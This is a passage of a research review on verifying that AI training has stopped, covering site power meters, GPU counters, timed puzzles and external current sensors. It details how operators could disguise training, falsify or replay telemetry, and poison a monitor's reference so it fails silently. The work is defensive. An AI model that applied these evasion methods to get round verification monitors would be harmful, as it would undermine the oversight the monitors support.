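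Meta reports a stronger result from a working cluster. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Their smoothing program runs throwaway calculations all the time but cuts back when these start to compete with the training job. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. In whole-site measurements, the researchers found the training pulses "completely mitigated". They wanted to protect the power supply, so they had no need to look for the faint regularities that a verifier would search for. But the result is strong evidence that a large training run can look steady on an ordinary site meter, even when its operator is not trying to hide it.

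The absence of swings therefore can't confirm that training has stopped. A verifier also can't treat smoothing as a sign of bad faith, because operators have good reason to install it. Rack batteries hide the swings only from meters on the grid side, so a meter between the battery and the servers would still register them. Moving the meter doesn't help if the GPUs run throwaway calculations, because their own power then no longer falls between steps.

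Smoothing can also make the end of a run look less abrupt. NVIDIA notes that power stations may need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sharp increase in demand, and that a sudden drop leaves the grid with surplus energy. If an operator limits how fast a cluster's power can change for this reason, it may stay high for a while after the training job ends. A verifier should allow for this delay before treating high power after the declared stop as a violation.

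It is uncertain how many sites will rely on each method. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives NVIDIA's built-in feature a service life of one to two years, depending on use, and rejects it as a long-term solution. Choukse and colleagues acknowledge that the feature wears out, but consider its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU. Oracle has deployed software smoothing on machines it already owned and tested it on real training jobs, so training on older hardware won't necessarily produce visible power swings either.

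### What is visible from outside the site

An outside observer must first find the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because it distinguishes data centres from other large buildings. Finding a large share of the world's AI chips takes much more work. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue AI sites, but those it identified held only 15% of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips. It searched only for large, visible sites, so a wider search could find more.

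A satellite image of cooling equipment shows that a building probably contains many computers, but not whether they are running AI. Meta put the cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe in five buildings of one of its traditional data centres, with air cooling and no central liquid-cooling system. Someone looking from above could easily mistake them for ordinary cloud computing facilities.

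Electricity use is just as ambiguous. A utility can tell that a customer is drawing 100 megawatts but not what equipment is using it, and many other businesses need large, steady supplies. Even if the observer already knows that the site holds AI chips, the load mainly shows how busy they are. Vercellino and colleagues' simulated 10-megawatt training site had about 2,840 servers and peaked at 7.3 megawatts. The servers would draw about 1.2 megawatts if they were all idle, so the utility would easily notice if the whole site stopped work. But if the operator switched them all from training to heavy inference serving at 2.8 kilowatts each, the load would be about 8 megawatts, and the utility could not tell from its records that training had ended.

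Thermal images are ambiguous in the same way. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, so an infrared image of the cooling equipment is at best a rough measure of total power. It might help to distinguish a busy site from an idle one, but training and serving at the same power give off the same amount of heat. Weather complicates the comparison. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling needed more power in summer and, for short periods, more than they had planned for.

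Nor can routine utility readings capture the swings within training steps. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Consider an H100 that draws 700 watts for 80% of each one-second step and 100 watts for the rest. Its average power is

0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 100 = 580 watts.

A 15-minute reading averages 900 of these steps and gives the same 580 watts as a serving GPU that draws that amount continuously. Even if 100,000 GPUs swing together by tens of megawatts, the swing doesn't appear in the average. Slow records may still show interruptions of several minutes, such as a failed run that leaves the cluster waiting for a restart, but a serving outage could look the same.

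To follow a one-second rhythm, a meter has to take more than two readings a second without averaging the swings away. Meta's rack power supplies would be too slow, because they average readings over a second and Meta's monitoring system records the result only every few seconds. Kimpson and colleagues have worked out the minimum specification for a site meter that could detect training. A verifier would need the operator or the utility to allow a dedicated meter of this kind on the supply.

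## Experiments that read the GPU's own counters

A site meter measures the combined power draw of thousands of machines, but each GPU also takes its own readings. On NVIDIA hardware, a program on the server can collect these readings through NVML, the company's standard monitoring library. They describe one chip at a time and include quantities that a power meter can't measure, such as memory use. Researchers first used them to identify jobs on machines whose users weren't disguising their work. Later work tested whether the readings can also reveal disguised training.

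### Early work at MIT

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs from an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* and invited others to work out which neural network each job was running. The recordings held seven readings per GPU, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power, taken about nine times a second. The team took one minute from each recording and reduced it to 28 numbers: the variance of each reading and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Their best classifier picked the right network out of 26 for 93.02% of recordings when given a minute from the middle of the job, but for only 81.80% when given the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever network follows.

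Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, scored above 95% on the same data by summarising each recording from start to finish. This method is less useful on a live cluster, where the job is still running. The score may also be too high, because the team split individual GPU recordings between development and testing. A job on several GPUs produced several recordings, so the same job could appear in both sets.

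All the labelled jobs were training jobs, and neither MIT team tried to separate training from serving or idling. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless cites the 95% figure as accuracy in identifying AI training. The teams' results do show that the readings are detailed enough to tell one network from another. Ansari also noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

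### Nine signals, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and of the memory, and the data sent and received over the link between the GPU and its server. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU. Other researchers identified types of inference with a more detailed profiling tool, which increased the running time by at least 1,200%.

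The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of them. Another 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and 34 recordings of idle GPUs. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, and no run used more than eight GPUs.

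The classifier judges one window at a time, usually 30 seconds long, from 166 numbers called features. Thirteen summary statistics for each of the nine signals, such as the average and the range, make up 117 of them. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself k seconds later:

r(k) = correlation between x(t) and x(t + k), for k = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

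A signal that repeats every ten seconds has a high autocorrelation at a lag of ten seconds, written r(10). The researchers calculated autocorrelations for utilisation, power and memory. The other features include the ratio of power to utilisation, how fast memory use grows and the share of time the GPU is idle.

One reading a second is too slow to follow one-second training steps. It is fast enough for Meta's 20-second steps, but a 30-second window holds only one and a half of them. The classifier therefore probably relies less on the rhythm of individual steps than on clues such as how steady the power is and how memory use changes over time.

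Rahman and Tajdari combined the features with a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and estimates how likely the window is to be training. The forest averages these estimates. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the recordings, and each test is chosen from only a dozen or so random features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest classified 98.21% of windows correctly. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 89.81%, so much of the information must lie in how the features combine.

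A simpler test based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched from memory, would have caused many false alarms. The researchers ran inference on an H100 in 286 configurations and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each. In 101 of them, or 35.3%, it was within the range for training. It was especially close to that of training when the model was reading a long prompt.

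For practical use, the paper proposes two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from other work. The second separates training from inference using only patterns over time, without the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed, which differ from one GPU model to another. The paper presents the energy used by the backward pass as the one clue that an evader can't remove, but it plays little direct part in the second step.

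### False alarms in a large cluster

To measure accuracy, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, keeping all windows from one run in the same group, and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four. The classifier had a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. These figures cover all runs, including the disguised ones, for which the classifier had usually learned from other runs with the same disguise.

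Suppose that an honest operator has stopped training and now serves customers on 10,000 GPUs. At any moment the classifier would flag about

10,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 GPUs.

A verifier that treated each flag as a violation would constantly accuse this operator, so it has to combine verdicts. For instance, it could require three flags in a row from separate windows. If errors were independent, the chance of three false flags on one GPU would be 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000, so on average fewer than one of the 10,000 GPUs would meet the condition by accident. Three windows of real training would all be flagged about 97% of the time (0.989³ ≈ 0.97).

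The errors are probably not independent from one window to the next. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If random noise caused most of the errors, the two-minute windows, with 24 times as much data, should have removed nearly all of them. It seems more likely that some workloads resemble training for as long as they run. In that case, the same 300 or so GPUs would set off the alarm in window after window, and requiring three flags in a row would barely help.

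The verifier could instead watch the total number of flags. With independent errors, an honest cluster would average 306 flags with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694) ≈ 17.

Secret training on 100 of the GPUs would add about 96 flags, more than five standard deviations. But many copies of one chat service behave alike, so a change in its software or in users' habits could set off hundreds of false alarms at once. The verifier would first have to learn the site's normal variation during a period when it had other reasons to believe no training was running.

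Even the 3.06% may not apply to a cluster that has switched from training to serving customers. Such a cluster mainly serves many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari list among the kinds of work they didn't test. They also don't list any run as reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating answers and might escape detection more often than ordinary training.

### Unfamiliar GPUs and idle machines

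An inspector may encounter a GPU model that was not available when the classifier was developed. To simulate this, the researchers fitted the classifier to data from eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.8% and 99.4%. Many of the same programs had run on the other GPUs, so this is strong evidence that the method works on new hardware but weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of workload. When the researchers instead left out ordinary workloads one at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%.

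The good transfer depends on data from a variety of chips. A classifier fitted to one data-centre GPU model was consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but one fitted to a single consumer model often did worse than chance (below 50%) on data-centre hardware.

Idle GPUs are probably the easiest case, since their utilisation is near zero, but the paper gives no separate error rate for them. The basic verdict is "not training" for both idle GPUs and those serving customers. A verifier can learn more from the raw readings. Low utilisation and empty memory indicate that no program has loaded anything onto the GPU. If utilisation is low but 58 gigabytes of memory are in use, the GPU could be holding a suspended training job or a chat service waiting for requests. A power meter would not show that the memory was in use. The collection lists no suspended training jobs, so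 it is uncertain how the classifier would label one.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both operator and verifier over five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training as other work, tried them on the existing classifier, and refitted it with recordings of the new disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. After refitting, the classifier recognised 100% of the disguises it had learned from, but a real operator might invent one that the verifier has no recordings of. So they also left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier to everything else, and tested it on the missing family.

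Average detection was above 90% for 15 of the 20 families, and 99.6% or higher for the four families that spread training over several GPUs. The lowest rate against an evader without inside knowledge was 59.1%. In the fifth round, the evader knew how the previous classifier worked, and detection fell to 87.4% for one family and 42.6% for the other. The 42.6% rate was for light fine-tuning that changes few of a model's weights, which is very different from the kind of run a developer would promise to stop.

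The average over all 20 families is 92.2%, but a concealing operator would choose the best disguise available, so the lowest figures matter more. Even these may be too favourable to the verifier. The refitted classifier had learned from related disguises, and the researchers had added some features in response to particular tricks. When an operator first uses a new disguise, the verifier has only its existing classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's results for that situation are much less consistent:

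| Round | Detection by the existing classifier | Detection after refitting, with the tested disguise left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The existing classifier performed much better in round 4 than in the first three rounds, which suggests that training on some disguises helps it detect later ones. Its detection rate could still drop to 6% against the evader with inside knowledge. A verifier would have to keep its classifier secret and replace it if anyone copied it. The verifier would also need recordings of new disguises, but a successful disguise sets off few alarms.

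A low detection rate per window may still be enough to expose a long training run. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If the classifier flagged 42.6% of them, it would raise about 51 flags an hour, compared with about four on a GPU that isn't training, at the average false-alarm rate. This helps only if the missed windows are scattered through each run, because longer monitoring won't expose a run that escapes detection throughout. The family averages don't show whether any runs do.

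Disguising a training run also slows it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this slowdown makes disguise uneconomic for the largest models, but they leave open how much speed an evader with inside knowledge would lose.

The researchers attribute the strong results for several GPUs partly to communication between the chips. None of the nine signals directly measures NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a data-centre server, so the classifier must have detected its effects on other readings. The researchers expect this communication to stay distinctive in training on thousands of GPUs, which requires much more of it, but they tested no more than eight GPUs in one server. All their disguises used PyTorch, a standard programming framework. An operator able to write its own low-level GPU code could try disguises they didn't test.

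### Whether the readings are genuine

All of these results assume that the verifier receives genuine readings. On an honest machine the counters seem fairly accurate. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the two records second by second. During ordinary work, the power at the wall followed

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU's reported power + 76 watts.

The slope is close to 1, so each extra watt in the GPU's reading corresponded to about one extra watt at the wall. Some disguises also kept the CPU busy, and for these the plug measured 180–230 watts beyond the GPU's reported power, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

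The readings are much less trustworthy when the operator owns the hardware and controls all its software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an operator could report made-up values, or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job runs. Rahman acknowledges the problem in a project description on the funding site Manifund, and mentions weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries and in any operating system that runs beside the AI job. A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would be analysing the wrong data.

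Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a working system needs three hardware-backed protections:

- A tamper-resistant path from the GPU's sensors to the monitoring program, so that the operator's software can't change the values on the way.
- An authenticated channel to the verifier. The monitored machine signs each report with a key rooted in its hardware and includes a random number that the verifier has just sent. A replayed report would contain the wrong number.
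- Secure start-up for the monitoring software, with proof that the program and classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Each protection depends on the others. A signature, for example, shows which machine sent a report, but if the operator's software has already changed the values, the machine will sign the false ones.

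Commercial products provide some of what the three protections require. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service uses a program on each server to send GPU readings to the company. On NVIDIA's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the GPU can also produce signed evidence that its firmware and configuration are unaltered, which NVIDIA checks daily or on demand. But NVIDIA describes the signatures as evidence about firmware and configuration, not about the power and utilisation readings. When it first announced the software in December 2025, NVIDIA also called the telemetry "customer managed and customizable". Telemetry that the customer controls is suitable for maintenance but not for checking on the customer.

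On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. NVIDIA wants to combat smuggling by verifying the identity and location of GPUs, not to find out what they are computing. The service covers just over 100,000 GPUs. The requirement could still make operators more used to outside monitoring. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), one hardware supplier said it would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips.

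Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest option against a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas that chipmakers build into processors, including in a low-cost attack on the protections around NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's system is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state that owns the machines could attempt.

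### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust neither the server nor the GPU. Their verifier sends the GPU a problem and times the answer instead of reading counters. A GPU that is busy with something else, or has filled its memory, should respond late.

One of the four probes times how long the GPU takes to find an input whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, falls below a target. The GPU can only guess, so if each guess succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p guesses on average. The time for a single search has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average over n searches has a relative error of about 1/√n, and an estimate within about 10% requires about 100 searches. If another job used 30% of the GPU's capacity, the average time should rise to roughly 1/0.7 times its usual value, an increase of about 43%, which 100 searches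 would reveal.

The second probe uses the tensor cores, the circuits that perform most of an AI model's arithmetic. The GPU multiplies two square matrices A and B, each with 32,768 rows, and returns the product C. To check C without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector v and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five that the team used. The five checks together take about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than computing C. The third probe is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. Its timing varies much less than the guessing puzzle's.

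The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data into the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. The delay is roughly

extra time ≈ amount of data fetched / speed of the link.

On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of test data, the gap was more than 350 milliseconds. When the team also ran a language model with 72 billion weights, part of the test data no longer fit on the GPU and the answers slowed visibly.

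This evidence is much less direct than Rahman and Tajdari's. Monfared and colleagues ran their probes alongside inference, never alongside training, and they don't give detection or false-alarm rates. Their tests can detect that something is competing for the GPU, but an honest chat service would compete for it too. The probes also interfere with permitted work. The three calculation puzzles run continuously, which uses power and slows the service. The memory test uses almost no extra power but takes up memory that a serving GPU needs.

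The memory test is better suited to a cluster whose operator has promised to leave it idle, because an honest operator would not need the memory. Filling 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes with test data would leave only about 20, too little for the 1.5-billion-weight training job that used 58 gigabytes in Stoyanov and colleagues' experiment. A paused job held in GPU memory would also have to be removed, but the test would not detect one saved to disk. The operator could still cheat by having an undeclared GPU of the same model solve the puzzles while the declared one trains, because Monfared and colleagues' method can identify the model of GPU but not the individual chip. The verifier would therefore need to know how many GPUs the operator has.

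## Experiments with a current sensor outside the GPU

Counters and timed puzzles both depend on output from a machine that the operator controls. A verifier can instead use its own sensor to measure the current flowing into each GPU. The current changes with the work the chip is doing, and the sensor needs no connection to the server's software. In autumn 2026, two studies tested how well this works on the H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

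### A coil around the power cable

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a loop of finely wound wire that closes around a power cable without touching the metal inside. When the current in the cable changes, so does the magnetic field around it, and the changing field produces a small voltage in the coil. IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)* gives the relationship as

voltage = M × rate of change of the current, or E = M·(dI/dt),

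where M depends on the size of the coil and how densely it is wound. An electronic circuit then adds up the voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. The end of the wire runs back through the middle of the coil, which cancels the effect of currents outside the loop, such as those in a neighbouring cable.

A steady current produces no voltage at all. The probe in both studies registers only changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure how much energy a GPU uses, and a verifier would still need an ordinary meter for that. A training run that takes one step a second also repeats much too slowly for the probe to register the rhythm directly. But the current constantly ripples at higher frequencies, and the ripple becomes stronger or weaker as the GPU moves from one kind of work to another. The researchers track this with the envelope, the typical size of the ripple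 over a very short time:

envelope = √(average of current² over 2 milliseconds).

If training repeats once a second, the envelope rises and falls once a second too.

An operator that controls the server's software can falsify the GPU's counters but not the coil's readings, because the verifier owns the coil and the recorder. Software on the GPU can change the readings only by changing what the GPU does, which usually slows the hidden work. The operator could still interfere by hand, for example by moving the coil. The verifier would therefore need physical access to the machines, tamper-resistant equipment and probably a continuous presence on site.

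### Five seconds of current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped the probe around the supply cable of one H200 and took about ten million readings a second. Each recording, or trace, lasted five seconds. They ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, in four ways: inference, fine-tuning of all the weights, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, and fine-tuning with several small batches before each weight update. They recorded ten traces of each model run in each way, for a total of 680. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data and leaving the GPU idle.

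Like Rahman and Tajdari, they used two random forests in sequence, this time with 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the ripple is spread across frequencies, and the other eight describe the envelope, including how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None of the 30 depends on the absolute size of the current.

To test the forests on unfamiliar models, the researchers kept all the traces of a model together and left out some models each time. The forests put 97% of traces in the right class. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 54.8% of the time, since 510 of the 930 traces were training. The researchers also calculated an F1 score for each class,

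F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of traces given a class's label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of traces in a class that are given its label. The average over the three classes was 0.955. Because this average weights each class equally, the slightly lower figure suggests that the forests did worse on the smaller classes, inference and non-AI work, than on training. Some of those errors would be false alarms against an honest operator.

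The researchers didn't need such a high sampling rate. Accuracy was still 94.6% when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second. That is a lower sampling rate than CD audio uses, so a verifier wouldn't need laboratory-grade recorders for every GPU.

### Why the optimiser update stands out

The backward pass consists largely of the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass, so the envelope stays fairly flat through both. The optimiser update, which has no equivalent in inference, is limited by memory speed, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. During the update, the ripple in the current briefly weakens, and more of what remains is at low frequencies.

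Almost all of the signal was below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of training differed most below 200 Hz. This explains why accuracy barely fell when the researchers discarded most of the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp gave inference and training the same batch size for each model, so the forests couldn't use batch size to tell them apart. But their inference traces contain only prefill, so the 97% result doesn't cover decode, which takes up much of a chat service's time and is also limited by memory speed.

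Every training trace also contained at least one complete weight update, but a trace of a very large run might not. Scher and Thiergart put one training step of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model at 6.2 seconds, so at least about a fifth of five-second windows would not contain a complete update. A verifier would need to record such a run for at least one full step before concluding that no update had occurred.

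### Four disguises and what they cost

The researchers then tried four ways an operator might make training look like inference: splitting up the weight update, slowing the work down, mixing training with real inference, and mixing light fine-tuning with inference. They recorded 170 traces of each and tested three versions of the detector. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models.

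| Training | Fitted without any disguised training | Fitted to the three other disguises | Fitted to all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight update split up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Light fine-tuning mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
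| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column matters most because an operator can choose a disguise that the verifier has never recorded. The detector still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises. It handled unfamiliar models better than unfamiliar disguises.

Light fine-tuning was the exception because it changes so few weights. The weight update took up about 1% of each trace, or 50 milliseconds, and the features describe the whole five seconds, so the brief change hardly affected them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself, wherever it occurs in the trace. It measures how far the envelope drops:

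depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope / median of the envelope).

A depth of 0 means the ripple never weakens. The disguised traces had a median depth of about 0.68, so the ripple briefly fell to about a third of its usual strength. The rule changes a verdict from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal within it is below 10,000 cycles a second. The second condition excludes dips that occur only because the GPU is waiting, since an idle GPU's faint current is mostly high-frequency noise.

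With this rule, detection of the fourth disguise rose to at least 98%. The researchers chose the threshold so that the rule would cause no new false alarms on their own recordings, but it did cause some when they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the others. They also designed the rule after seeing which disguise had escaped detection, so the 98% is weaker evidence of how well the rule would detect a new disguise.

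All four disguises made training slower. The researchers measured the cost as the loss of training speed compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model:

cost = 1 − (tokens per second in disguise / tokens per second without it).

The disguises reduced training throughput by 28.1% to 69.3%, so training on the same number of tokens would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced throughput by 33.8% to 69.3% on the four models with reported figures. These percentages understate the slowdown because they use full fine-tuning as the baseline, and undisguised light fine-tuning is usually much faster. This disguise also limits what the model can learn.

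Scher and Thiergart suggested that making training 20% slower might be enough to disguise it as inference, and that a state could tolerate this. The measured slowdowns are larger but not obviously prohibitive. A forum post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that a slowdown would deter a company that needs to make money, but not an operator that has other motives and can pay more and wait longer.

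The same post's stronger objection to tests of this kind is that a concealing operator would know exactly how the detector worked, because two states that distrust each other would both want to inspect it before agreeing to it. None of the four disguises here was tuned against the detector, so the detection rates could overstate how well it would catch such an operator. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret and changing them regularly.

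### Checking for the declared work instead

A classifier of this kind has to recognise training on machines the verifier has never measured, run by someone who may be trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult. The monitored country might use different software, model designs or even chips from those in the verifier's recordings. It might also be able to disguise training by changing only a few easily measured properties. For example, if training usually keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator could halve the speed of training to match inference.

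They proposed recording the permitted work on the operator's own machines. An inspector would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the cluster was running, say, inference on a particular model, and measure the chips while it ran. After that, the inspector would no longer need the code. For this signature check, the verifier would keep measuring the chips and compare their behavior with the recordings. An operator hiding training would have to make it look like one specific workload, which should be harder than making it look unlike training in general.

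The method could also protect the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expected that a model answering questions about sport would look much the same from outside as one answering questions about cybersecurity, so an inspector could watch the model work on harmless questions. The inspector would still see valuable code, so they suggested that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with restricted contact with their home country. They rated the technical feasibility as high, with less than two years of development, but didn't know how stable a signature would be over time, how finely the verifier would have to divide up the permitted workloads, or how often inspectors would have to investigate a false alarm.

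In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found no earlier test of a signature check with measurements taken outside the chip, and ran one. Kimpson, who also led the study of energy totals, used the same type of probe to make 23.4 hours of recordings on an H200, all with one language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The prohibited work included ordinary training and five kinds of disguised training, such as training that alternated with inference or ran alongside it on the same GPU.

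### From current to alarm

Kimpson's detector is an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. Each of its 500 trees takes a sample of windows, picks a feature and a cut-off at random, divides the windows into two groups, and keeps dividing them in the same way. A window that resembles many others takes many divisions to separate from them, while an unusual one takes only a few. The method turns this into a score:

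score = 2^(−average number of divisions / c).

With the software's standard sample of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that takes about 10 divisions scores 0.5, and one that takes five scores about 0.71. Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 five-second windows of declared work and gave it no examples of training.

The forest outputs a score, which needs a threshold to become a verdict. To set the threshold, Kimpson used recordings of declared work from a different day, with 170 windows of decode and 170 of idling, and chose 0.629, the score that 95% of those windows stayed below. The recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold together form the reference.

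The monitor starts a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five successive windows are above the threshold. The alarm ends after five windows in a row below it. Each second falls within five successive windows, so one unusual second could cause a false alarm by itself despite the three-of-five rule.

With a complete reference, the check flagged 100% of the windows in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9% for each of the other disguises. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings that included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, close to the fastest the three-window rule allows. That count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active. In all 188, training took turns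 with inference, so the test provides little evidence of how quickly the monitor would respond to other disguises.

The same day contained 8.8 hours of declared work without hidden training, and the monitor raised one false alarm. Most of that time, 8.35 hours, was idling, which is when the alarm occurred. Only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, was decode, and none was prefill. Half an hour without an alarm is limited evidence. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475λ). That chance falls to 5% when

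λ = −ln(0.05) / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour.

The true rate for decode could therefore be as high as six an hour. Even the better-measured rate for idling would be a problem in a large cluster. One alarm in 8.35 hours is 0.12 an hour, or about 1,200 an hour across 10,000 idle GPUs. But the false alarm was brief, and a training GPU would stay in alarm for most of the run, so a verifier looking for a long run could ignore short alarms and still have a good chance of finding it.

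### Loud and silent failures

The check depends entirely on its reference, and Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong. In one case, the inspectors make an honest mistake and record only decode, although the operator declared prefill, decode and idling. The monitor still flagged all the training that ran beside inference, but it was also in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

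A small change to the same reference made the monitor fail without raising any alarms. Kimpson again fitted the forest only to decode, but set the threshold using both decode and idling. Because the forest had not been fitted to idling, it gave idling high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores for hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so a verifier who saw only its output could not have told it from the monitor that worked.

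An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure if it managed to train while the inspectors were recording. The threshold is particularly vulnerable because it is the score that 95% of the recorded windows stay below. If training makes up 5% of them, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. Adding 18 training windows (90 seconds in total) to the 340 windows reduced detection of one run beside inference from 100% to zero.

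If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest treats training as normal and gives it low scores. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor missed every window of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all the light fine-tuning. Training had to make up about 60% of the recordings to hide the run beside inference.

The absence of an alarm is therefore no evidence that a cluster isn't training. The verifier has to test the monitor by running known training work and checking that an alarm follows. A working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one with the silently raised threshold flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the change. But a test with ordinary training misses some failures. After Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary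 training but missed the disguised run completely. The test therefore has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as it would in a real attempt to hide training.

### Making recordings that the verifier can trust

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator can't train. This may be the hardest part of the method. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running. Kimpson compares the problem to arms control, where inspectors can check a nuclear warhead against a template but must first establish that the template came from a genuine warhead.

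The recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson fitted a small reference to ten windows from about four minutes of decode and repeated this for runs on three days. On average, each reference flagged 11% of the rest of its own run but 29% of decode from the other days. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 5 of the 850 windows of decode recorded on four days, and each of the five was the first window of its run.

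The idle signature was less stable. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day used to set the threshold, but only 0.1% the day before. The recorder may be part of the reason. It took about 200,000 readings a second without first filtering out ripples faster than half that rate, so they showed up falsely as slower ones. This made almost no difference during training, but an idle GPU's current is so weak that the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. The idle signature might therefore reflect the recording equipment as much as the GPU, and a verifier that replaced the equipment might have to record the signature again. A suitable filter would remove the false signal, but Kimpson didn't test whether it would make the idle signature more stable.

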